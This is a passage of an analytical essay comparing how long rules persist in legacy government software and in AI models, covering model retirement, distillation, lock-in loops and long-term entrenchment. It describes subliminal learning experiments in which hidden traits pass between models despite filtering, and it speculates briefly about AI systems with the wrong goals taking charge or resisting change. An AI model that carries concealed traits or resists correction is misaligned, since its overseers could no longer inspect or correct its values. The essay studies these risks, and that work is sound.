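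Similarly, the dated text models that OpenAI plans to shut down between December 2026 and April 2027 will have lasted about 12 to 30 months. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for its main models, while Anthropic gives at least 60 days. Google Cloud sets a Gemini model's retirement date once the next stable version is out.

A median of 14 months is about a twentieth of the 24-year half-life estimated for the states' COBOL systems. The main reason for the difference is that a state can run its own program for as long as it likes, but an agency that rents a model over the internet has to stop using it when the developer retires it.

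This also affects rules that an agency has trained into a model. When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the versions that customers have fine-tuned, or trained further for a particular task. From January 6, 2027, customers will no longer be able to start new training jobs on its self-service platform. An agency that trained a rule into a model this way will have to move the rule into the model's instructions or find another supplier.

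Agencies can avoid forced retirement by using an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI released two in August 2025 for teams that want to use their own machines, according to its *Model Release Notes*. An agency that built its claims process around one of them could still be using it in 2055, so an open-weight model could last as long as a COBOL program. The short lifetimes are therefore evidence only about rented models.

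Even a rented model may remain available after its vendor retires it. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, after 22 months, but still offers it to paying subscribers and to developers who ask. It has also promised to preserve its models' weights, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Opus 3 has therefore ended if the test is general availability, but not if the test is whether the model still exists.

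### How often developers revise their principles

OpenAI published the first Model Spec in 2024. Its release notes list revisions on September 12, October 27 and December 18, 2025, and on August 18, 2026. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects company announcements, lists another on October 29, 2026. These five revisions came 45, 52, 243 and 72 days apart.

Individual rules last longer than that, because each edition keeps much of the one before. The October edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), opens with three goals: to empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm, and to maintain the company's "license to operate". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), from March, lists the same three after the December revision. Most of the listed changes added or clarified something, such as principles for users under 18. Treating each edition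 as a new set of rules would understate how long the rules last, just as counting a new platform as the end of a rule does for legacy software.

The August 2026 revision removed outdated guidance for models that predate "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI had already given an example of advice that newer models no longer needed, to show their work before answering a hard calculation. If the revision removed that advice, the rule ended because it no longer served its purpose. The $2,000 asset limit in Supplemental Security Income has had no such review in decades.

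Anthropic made a larger change in January 2026, when it replaced the list of separate principles it had published in 2023 with a new constitution. The new document explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants, so it is hard to compare with the old list line by line. A principle from the list may survive as part of an explanation.

Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec and the public can comment, but a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. Institutions that build on OpenAI's models can override many of the defaults but none of the hard rules, which apply to all of them. A thousand agencies using the same model would therefore be closer to one observation than to a thousand of how long a hard rule lasts. The same is true of the 54 tax systems that depended on one replacement program.

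Revision dates also don't show when behaviour changes. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, and training may lag behind that. A study of how long rules last would therefore have to test the models themselves.

### What passes from one model to the next

Developers want values to carry over between models, so they train each new model on largely the same principles and can reuse their tests. If every model started afresh, fast turnover would remove values quickly. Deliberate retraining is probably the most reliable way for a value to pass from one model to the next, and outsiders can at least read the published principles.

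Values might also pass by a route that nobody intended. Developers often train one model on another's outputs, a technique called *distillation*. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes it as one of the most widely used techniques in building language models. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that it can transmit traits unrelated to the training material, and called this "subliminal learning". Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the design:

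1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything besides numbers and separators.
3. They train a "student" model on the remaining lists without telling it about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal and compare its answers with those it gave before training.

The student model sometimes names cats much more often, even though its training data mentioned no animals. The effect is most consistent when the teacher and student come from the same original model, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026).

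Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It appeared when they trained the student with LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the rest unchanged, but disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also usually disappeared when the student's instructions changed. In one test with a preference for wolves, they used an opening line during training to tell the student that it was ChatGPT. The student then mentioned a wolf in 97.9 percent of its answers with that line in place, compared with 13 percent without any opening line and a baseline of 8.9 percent.

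Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, disagree about the training method, because they produced the effect in a small model while training all of its weights. They also tested pairs of different models. For each pair they trained many students and counted those that liked the teacher's animal more than any comparison student did. (The comparison students had learned from an unbiased teacher.)

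| Teacher and student | Students that beat every comparison | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights but reordered training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| A Pythia model and an OLMo model, which have different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

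The last column leaves out the students that failed to beat every comparison, so the typical gain between different models is even smaller. This may explain why *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between an OLMo model and a Qwen model. In its six tests, preference for the animal fell in four students, and the largest rise was 1.3 points. A study that trains only a few students could easily miss an effect that appears in one student out of seven.

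Some traits cross between models more easily than others. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), researchers told a Qwen teacher that it was another model, such as GPT, and removed every mention of that name from its outputs. A Gemma student trained on those outputs came to rank the assigned identity first for all five identities tested.

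Filtering is a weak defence. Tang and colleagues built new number lists that matched the teacher's only in how often each number appeared, so a reviewer who read every line would have found nothing to delete. In their Pythia models, these lists still produced 40 to 92 percent of the original effect.

These experiments show that a trait can pass unnoticed from one model to the next. They don't show that a moral or political value lasts through many generations of commercial models, since most of them concern favourite animals and stop after one step. Repeated copying is demanding. If each generation keeps a share *r* of a trait's strength and a new generation arrives every 14 months, then:

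```
half-life in years = (14 / 12) * ln(0.5) / ln(r)

r = 0.50:   1.2 years
r = 0.90:   7.7 years
r = 0.97:  27 years
r = 0.99:  80 years
```

Each generation of models would have to keep about 97 percent of the trait to match the 24-year half-life of the states' COBOL systems. Accidental transfer between different models looks far too weak to achieve this. A written principle that staff copy word for word into the next edition easily meets that rate until someone edits it.

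### Feedback between models and their users

Values may also persist by passing from one model to the next through users. Users pick up opinions from a model and repeat them in later conversations, and developers train the next model on those conversations. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this loop makes a population converge on false beliefs that are hard to dislodge. They use "lock-in" to mean that a set of beliefs has become dominant and persistent, a much weaker condition than the millions of years in Finnveden and colleagues' definition.

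Their mathematical model has one AI system and a group of people, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each person makes noisy measurements and tells the AI what they believe. The AI combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinions, so the same measurements count again in every round. The group is certain to miss the truth if:

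```
number of people * AI's trust in each person * each person's trust in the AI > 1
```

Trust of 1 means giving another's belief as much weight as one's own. With 100 people, trust of 0.1 in each direction gives exactly 1, so slightly more trust meets the condition. A larger group meets it more easily if trust stays the same, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows.

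They also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played people with opinions taken from an online debating forum. In each round the copies consulted an "authority" whose only information was the copies' own beliefs. On all four topics, opinions ended up clustered near one extreme. However, the simulation included no outside evidence that could have reversed this shift.

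The real-world evidence comes from 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in the users' messages. This variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5-turbo. They also looked for sudden bends in the trend on the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure, variety turned downward each time, though the result for one switch was unclear on other measures. Among the heaviest users, all six measures of variety fell after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

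If the hypothesis is right, replacing AI models often could help opinions last. Replacing a legacy system can end an old rule, whereas each new model would reinforce what users had learned from the last one. But a year of data is too short to show lasting effects, and something else may have changed when the models were switched. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and would like AI companies to run randomised experiments.

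### Which mechanisms carry over

The mechanisms that hold legacy rules in place apply differently to rented models and to models that an agency runs itself.

| Mechanism | Rented model | Open-weight model on the agency's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Lost knowledge | Stronger for habits in the weights, weaker for written instructions | The same |
| Dependence | Weaker for any one model, unknown for the supplier | Probably about as strong as for COBOL |
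| Cost of testing | Stronger, because changes are frequent and answers vary | Stronger for each change, but changes may be rare |
| Budgets | Weaker, because they push old models out | Probably about as strong as for COBOL |
| Policy bent to the system | Unknown | Unknown |

**Lost knowledge.** A patient programmer can read a COBOL program and work out its rules, but nobody can do this reliably with a model's weights. OpenAI acknowledges that no one person can fully grasp its models' behaviour, training and consequences. By contrast, any official can read an agency's instructions.

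The loss of expertise among staff may matter more. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that institutions relying on AI will lose the people who could challenge it, leaving the values of 2026 in force after society's values have changed. In Sahoo's simulation, the loss becomes irreversible within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards. These figures come from the simulation's assumptions, not from observations of any institution. Developers have also revised their principles often so far. Still, if a model decides the difficult claims, new staff won't gain the decades of experience that California's unemployment agency relied on.

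**Dependence.** People can grow attached to a particular model. VentureBeat describes a passionate campaign by users to preserve GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and cites one critic who saw the campaign as a sign of how strongly the model influenced people. OpenAI still removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. Anthropic has published guidance for users who have to change models. Customers who depend on a rented model may get more time or some help, but the supplier decides whether to keep it available.

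An agency could depend on its supplier for much longer than on any one of the supplier's models, but no record is long enough to measure this. Software connected to a supplier's service also has to change when the service does. OpenAI used to store customers' instructions for them, but scheduled that service to end on November 30, 2026. It told customers to move the text into their own application code, and an agency that simply pastes it there has hardcoded its rules again.

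An agency that changes models every 14 months has to retest about twenty times in 24 years. The hypothetical 30-week project set aside 15 weeks for testing, well over the 60 days' minimum notice Anthropic gives before retiring a model. An agency short of time has a strong incentive to judge the new model against the old model's answers, which is also how COBOL migrations preserve old rules.

Models are also harder to test because they can answer the same question differently each time, whereas a conventional benefit program would give the same answer. Anthropic's newest interface no longer accepts the "temperature" setting, which developers had used to make answers less random. If a model gets a particular claim wrong in one run out of twenty, a single test run has a 95 percent chance of missing the problem, and testers would need 59 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it.

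Keeping an old COBOL system is usually cheaper in any given year than replacing it. The developer of a rented AI model has a financial reason to retire old versions instead. Anthropic's costs, for example, rise roughly in proportion to the number of models it keeps available. When a model is retired, an agency that rents it must spend money on switching. A state unemployment office with a shrinking grant might spend it all on keeping up with new models and have nothing left for reviewing its rules.

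**Policy can change to fit the system.** When OpenAI finds that training has produced behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec, it treats this as a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the Model Spec. Changing the Model Spec resembles Congress settling for a flat $600. How often OpenAI does this is not public. Compliance scores don't show it, because changing either the model or the rules can raise them. OpenAI attributed part of an early improvement to changes in its policies.

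AI could also reduce this pressure on lawmakers. If an agency's rules are written as plain-language instructions, paying an extra $25 for each child may take one new sentence, although the form and the database would still have to change.

Rules can persist through any of these mechanisms without anyone defending them. A model that acted to protect its own values would be enforcing them, and that case would need a different estimate of persistence.

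### A benefits office changes models

Suppose the invented state's benefits office rents a model to decide whether people who quit their jobs had good cause. The office has a page of instructions for the model and 200 test claims with approved answers. The developer announces that it will retire the model in 60 days. The office connects the replacement, keeps the instructions and tests, and adjusts the wording of the instructions until the new model passes. The switch affects four rules in different ways.

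| Rule | Where it sat | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits stop at $400 a week | Payment program | Survives, because the model never touches it |
| Caring for a sick relative is good cause | Instructions and tests | Survives |
| Accept the claim if the doctor's letter is late | Old model's weights | Mostly ends, though nobody decided to end it |
| The worker must have held the job for six months | Five outdated tests | Returns, although the legislature repealed it |

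The instructions require a doctor's letter but don't cover letters that arrive late. The old model accepted 90 percent of claims with late letters, and the new one accepts 40 percent. If there are 2,000 such claims a year, the new model refuses 1,000 more of them. None of the 200 tests includes a late letter, so the office sees a perfect score despite the change.

The six-month rule comes back a different way, through the office's tests. When the legislature repealed the rule last year, the office deleted the sentence from its instructions but forgot the five tests that expect a refusal. The office runs these tests only when it changes models. The new model fails them because it correctly approves the claims. The staff assume the model is at fault and add a sentence telling it to refuse, which puts the repealed rule back in force.

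The office could have avoided this by running the tests on the old model first. The old model would have failed the same five, which would have suggested that the tests were wrong. Recording the section of law behind each test would also help, because the office would then know which tests to delete when a section is repealed.

The office needs real claims to find the change in how late letters are treated. If it handles 100,000 claims a year, the two models give different results because of late letters in at least 1 percent of them. Running both models on 300 random claims gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of these differences, and a caseworker can then check the law to decide which model is right.

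This check would miss any habit the two models share, as they might if the developer had trained the new model on the old one's answers. The office could look for shared habits by having caseworkers review some of the claims on which the models agree. If they found one, the office could run the new model without the office's instructions. If the habit remained, it would probably be in the weights, which the office can't edit, though the office could add an instruction to override the habit.

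## Extrapolating from decades to centuries

The oldest government programs still in use are a little over 60 years old. Value lock-in, as Finnveden and colleagues define it, lasts for millions of years. Extrapolating from the first to the second requires either an argument that AI will remove whatever has ended rules in the past, or a mathematical curve extended far beyond the data.

### The argument for million-year lock-in

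Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues in detail that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to preserve a wide variety of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They mostly leave aside whether anyone would choose to do so.

An institution would first have to store its values in enough detail to settle cases that nobody foresaw. Later readers of a written constitution disagree about what it means. With AGI, the institution could store a whole mind, either a purpose-built AI or a digital copy of a person's brain, and start it up whenever a hard question arose. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

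The stored mind must then stay intact. Now and then a stored bit flips from 0 to 1 or back, and *error correction* repairs this by keeping spare information. In the simplest version, a computer stores every bit three times and regularly resets any odd one out to match the other two. This fails only if two of the three flip between checks. If each has a one in a million chance of flipping, the chance of failure is about three in a trillion:

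```
3 * (1 / 1,000,000)^2 = 3 / 1,000,000,000,000
```

Without repairs, there is no realistic prospect of keeping an AI model's data intact for a million years. A model that takes up a terabyte has 8 trillion bits, so for an even chance of keeping all of them intact that long, each bit would need a half-life of 8 million trillion years. Rosenthal, of Stanford University Libraries, disputes the common claim that preserving bits is a solved problem. Storage is cheap and very reliable, but people keep wanting to store more than they can afford to protect. Exact copying therefore depends on someone continuing to pay for it.

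Copies in different places protect against fires and earthquakes. If accidents destroy 1 percent of sites a year and the surviving sites replace what was lost, the chance of losing ten independent sites in the same year is one in a hundred billion billion. A disaster that hits every site at once is a much bigger threat. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of ending civilisation. At that rate, civilisation would have a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years. They expect an AI civilisation to do better, because asteroids and volcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by blocking sunlight, and machines could run on nuclear power.

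The institution also needs AI systems that pursue the stored values, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of this problem, because human-level AI would be enough and an institution without rivals could run slow and expensive checks. If nobody solves even the easier version, they expect AI systems with the wrong goals to end up in charge.

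Even well-designed systems might change their values as they learn. To prevent this, the institution could restart an original copy and ask it to judge what the experienced systems propose. It could also brief several copies in different ways and take a majority vote. If each of five copies had an independent 10 percent chance of going astray, the majority would do so less than 1 percent of the time, but voting doesn't help if all five share the same flaw. A very cautious institution could refuse to consider troubling arguments, or stop philosophical and technological progress altogether.

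Finally, the institution has to defeat its opponents. Finnveden and colleagues assume it begins with unchallenged military and economic power. It could then give every essential job to loyal AI systems, so a strike or a mutiny would not threaten it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes the same point about regimes, which can never be sure their human supporters will stay loyal.

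Using AI to watch everybody would be expensive, but perhaps not for long. By the paper's rough figures, renting enough chips to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022, so a full-time AI watcher for each person would have cost about $88,000 a year, far more than most people earn. According to the paper, the price of computing has fallen in the past by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. A hundredfold fall would bring the cost to $880 a year.

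Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and outside threats solid, but they are somewhat less certain of those about building loyal AI and preventing drift. They are especially confident that lock-in could last millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could last that long by stagnating.

### How a decade of control could become permanent

MacAskill describes other ways early choices could last. Powerful people might live indefinitely, design the preferences of the generations that replace them, or alter their own minds so that they can never change their beliefs. The usual sources of upheaval might also disappear. People might run out of major technologies to invent, one country might come to dominate the others, or defence might become so much easier than attack that nobody can take territory. MacAskill suggests that defence could gain this advantage once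 people settle other star systems, so whoever claimed a system first could keep it.

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. The estimate is a personal judgement, and it fits quite different forecasts. There might be a one in three chance that everything is settled this century and a two in three chance that nothing is, or it might be certain that some things will be settled and the rest left open. The estimate is separate from the forecast in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, which gives a better than one in three chance that an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI-driven progress, starts within ten years.

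A group could achieve lock-in in stages, without starting with technology that could sustain it for a million years. MacAskill describes leaders who can at first secure their power for only 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and then use those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Finnveden and colleagues made a similar point earlier, adding that a group could put off deciding exactly what to lock in.

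Whether the leaders escape depends on how their risk of failure changes. If each period is twice as long as the one before, 17 periods add up to about 1.3 million years. With invented failure rates:

| Chance of losing power in each period | Chance of lasting all 17 periods |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 131,000 |
| 10% | 17% |
| 1% | 84% |
| 10% in the first period, then half as much each time | 81% |

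In the first three rows, the leaders are certain to fall eventually, though it may take an extremely long time. In the last row, they have about an 81 percent chance of never falling, because the risks shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. To have a chance of never falling, an institution therefore has to keep getting better at surviving.

It also has to keep wanting to survive in the same form. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) applies the same idea to reflection, suggesting that a one-month pause in AI development might persuade leaders that they need another month. Jacob Watts commented on the essay that the story about leaders entrenching their power assumes their motives stay constant, whereas their motives would be changing during a pause. Leaders with 40 years to think might also change their minds, unless they had used some of the methods above to prevent it.

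### Which steps legacy software bears on

| Step in the argument | Evidence from legacy software |
|---|---|
| Store the values in detail | Programs store rules exactly but seldom record their purpose |
| Copy them without error | Strong: French tax rules gave the same results on every test after the move to a new compiler |
| Build AI that pursues them | None |
| Prevent drift | Weak: rules stayed in use because people kept maintaining and editing the programs |
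| Defeat opponents | A few cases, such as Robodebt, in which officials did the defending |

Evidence from legacy software most strongly supports the claim that exact copying is possible, which Finnveden and colleagues already considered solid. It provides almost no evidence about whether AI systems would stay loyal, a point on which they are less certain, and a much larger study of COBOL would not change this.

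Legacy software is also a poor model of something that preserves itself, because it needs upkeep. Without programmers to maintain it, an old program would stop working before its rules had been in force for a century. AGI could do the upkeep without human help, but then its own values would matter, because whoever maintains a program can also change it.

Rules in legacy software persisted mostly through inertia, which responds to challenges differently from enforcement. Suppose that changing a rule costs $10 million. Inertia protects the rule until somebody with the money thinks the change is worth more than that. Someone enforcing the rule can respond to a challenge by spending another $10 million, removing the challenger or making the next attempt illegal. Inertia and enforcement may look the same over a few decades, because serious challenges are rare. Over thousands of years, somebody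 will probably want almost any change badly enough to pay for it.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested in *Long Legacies* that standards such as the Windows operating system and ASCII, a code for storing text, might conceivably last for trillions of years through inertia alone, because users can't coordinate a switch. A reader replied that a change requiring a lot of effort is merely unlikely in any given year, so its probability approaches 1 over time. The reader is right if the yearly chance of change never drops below some minimum. A standard could avoid eventual replacement only if that chance kept falling quickly enough, as in the last row of the table of leaders. It is hard to see how inertia could keep lowering the chance once everyone already uses the standard.

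### Two curves that fit the same decades

Suppose a rule is 60 years old. At a constant hazard rate of 3 percent a year, close to one of the estimates for the states' COBOL systems, its age makes no difference to its prospects. The alternative is the *Lindy effect*, in which things that have lasted longer can expect to last longer still. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that one version of it follows a *Pareto curve* with an exponent of 1. On this curve, a 60-year-old rule has an even chance of lasting another 60 years, and a rule that reaches 120 has an even chance of lasting another 120. The chances of lasting another 200 years are:

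```
constant 3% a year:     exp(-0.03 * 200) = 0.0025, or 0.25%
Pareto, exponent 1:     60 / (60 + 200)  = 0.23,   or 23%
```

The forecasts differ by a factor of more than 90, partly because the curves start from different present-day hazard rates. The Pareto curve's hazard rate is 1 divided by the rule's age, which is only 1.7 percent a year for a 60-year-old rule. A fairer comparison uses a constant hazard rate that, like the Pareto curve, gives the rule an even chance of lasting another 60 years.

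| Further years | Constant 3% a year | Constant, half-life of 60 years | Pareto, exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 55% | 79% | 75% |
| 60 | 17% | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 0.25% | 10% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 6% |
| 1 million | Effectively zero | Effectively zero | 1 in 17,000 |

The last two columns differ by at most 5 percentage points in the first 60 years, but after a thousand years one forecast is about 6,000 times the other. A researcher who counted survivors after 20 years would need roughly 700 independent rules, all 60 years old at the start, for an 80 percent chance of telling the two forecasts apart. There are only 50 states, and their decisions aren't fully independent.

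Collecting more data from the same decades would help with the first few rows but not the last. Ord warns that forecasts from such curves can depend on what happens far beyond the oldest observation, where something nobody has modelled may make survival drop sharply. For embedded rules, that might be a revolution or a technology that makes the benefits system pointless. The curve might also underestimate how long rules last if AI starts to defend rules that previously survived through neglect.

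### Why a hazard rate might fall, or only seem to

A rule can become harder to remove as it ages, because more programs come to depend on it and more people have a reason to defend it. AI might add to this effect. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a loop in which institutions influence users, users influence AI systems, and AI systems influence institutions. In the model, the loop slows changes in values, and the slowing compounds. If real institutions behave like this model, hazard rates could fall without enforcement. In separate simulations, Qiu and colleagues found that people's opinions became less varied well before they locked in, so researchers might be able to detect such a loop early.

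However, a group's hazard rate can fall even if none of its members becomes any harder to remove. Take 100 rules, half with a constant hazard rate of 10 percent a year and half with 1 percent:

| Years since the start | Rules left at 10% a year | Rules left at 1% a year | Hazard rate of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 5.5% |
| 30 | 2.5 | 37 | 1.6% |
| 60 | 0.1 | 27 | 1.0% |

The fragile rules disappear first, so the ones that remain are mostly durable. Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that age had strengthened the rules. Embedded rules are likely to show this pattern because their chances of lasting differ from the start. A benefit cap that lawmakers raise with inflation, for example, is much less likely to stay unchanged than an obscure rounding rule.

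Uncertainty about a single rule's hazard rate has the same effect on a forecast. Suppose the rate is constant but unknown, and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 10 percent a year. If the rule survives for 60 years, the high rates become much less plausible. Ord's formula then gives a 23 percent chance of another 200 years, the same as the Pareto curve to the nearest percent. The forecast can therefore be 23 percent even if the rule has become no harder to remove with age.

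Such forecasts are very sensitive to the lowest rate considered possible. If the rate must be at least 0.5 percent a year, perhaps because a new government sometimes rewrites everything, the chance of lasting another 200 years drops from 23 percent to 9 percent, and the chance of lasting another thousand drops from about 6 percent to 0.04 percent. Ord shows that any such minimum eventually makes the Lindy effect fade.

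For a lock-in to last millions of years, a rule would need a hazard rate below about one in a million a year. By the rule of thumb for cases with no endings, showing that rules have a rate this low would take 3 million years of combined observation without a single ending, or 50,000 independent rules each observed for 60 years. Even then, the result would apply only to the conditions of those 60 years.

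Researchers can at least check whether a falling hazard rate is real by sorting rules by type, such as amounts, formulas and procedures, and seeing whether the rate still falls with age within each type. A better test would follow individual rules over time. If an agency's estimate for changing the same formula rose from 10 weeks in 1995 to 30 weeks in 2025, with a similar team and budget, that formula would have become harder to change.

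Software can also become more fragile with age. In *Why Does Software Rot?*, Hanson argues that systems adapted to one setting get harder to adapt to others. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire objects that Linux and the Apache web server have been patched for decades and have become more flexible. Hanson replies that both programs kept their basic design, and that people who need a different design have to start again. Benefits software fits Hanson's account fairly well, since amounts are often much easier to change than formulas.

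A long tail is still possible if the hazard rate rises with age. Suppose the rate grows in proportion to age, with an unknown slope that is equally likely to be anything from zero to some high limit. Ord's result implies that the forecast then approaches a Pareto curve with an exponent of 2, which gives a 60-year-old rule about a 5 percent chance of lasting another 200 years. The Lindy effect disappears only if the rate grows exponentially, as it does for people in old age.

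### Three readings of the record

One interpretation is that legacy software gives a lower bound on how long rules can persist, since if rules lasted for decades by accident, AI systems designed to last should preserve them for longer. Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, supports this view with the example of operating systems, which behave the same way after their owners replace the hardware. It thinks a digital regime could similarly remain stable indefinitely.

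The best objection to treating the record of legacy software as a lower bound is that AI may remove some of what made the old rules last. AI can read undocumented code and cut the cost of changing it, and suppliers retire rented models within a few years. Deliberately protecting a rule can also backfire by attracting attention. In Freitas-Groff's study, policies with more news coverage persisted less. Robodebt ended within five years despite its defenders, whereas France's odd rounding rule, which had no defenders, may have lasted for decades. The lower bound would hold only if rules in AI systems gained the protection of enforcement without losing that of neglect, which is difficult.

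The evidence can also be read as showing that embedded rules eventually change. By 2020, 22 states had moved their unemployment benefit systems off COBOL, and agencies usually corrected wrong rules within a few years of the public finding out. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson (2022) argues more broadly that software can be copied forever, yet it rots and its values often change. He adds that firms, cities and nations can also outlive their members, but they don't keep the same values.

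MacAskill replies that a long period of change doesn't show that change will continue, since a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. Legislatures, courts, journalists and outside funders ended most of the embedded rules whose endings are known, and a dominant AI-run institution could control all of them. Finnveden and colleagues argue similarly that foreign invasion, the deaths of leaders and new technology account for much of the instability of past governments, and that all three could stop. Their evidence on death is mixed, though, since they cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power for only four more years.

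This reply also depends on one institution having no serious rivals, and Hanson doubts that any single power will become that dominant. A reader of Forethought's summary asked what would happen if several immortal institutions with conflicting values fought one another, and suggested that natural selection would take over. MacAskill would presumably answer that strong defences could preserve a balance between them. If defences were too weak to do that, change would continue.

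The remaining reading is that legacy software is the wrong comparison. Software that calculates benefits has no goals and can't resist a programmer, whereas the longest forecasts assume AI systems that have goals and would resist being changed. Regimes and religions that tried to preserve themselves are closer precedents for those forecasts. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten, for instance, tried to end the worship of every god but Aten and had other gods' names erased, but the old religion gradually returned after his death. These precedents are imperfect too, because they all relied on human enforcers, who grew old and could change sides.

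This objection is mostly right about million-year lock-in, but it leaves out how lock-in begins. In MacAskill's account, an institution needs to last only a decade or so before it can start securing the next decade, and inertia can keep things in place for that long. At the estimated half-lives of 24 and 54 years for the states' COBOL systems, between 42 and 68 percent would survive their first 30 years without anyone defending them. Rules could last for more or less time than the systems they run on, but 30 years is long enough for people to start defending a rule that arose by accident.
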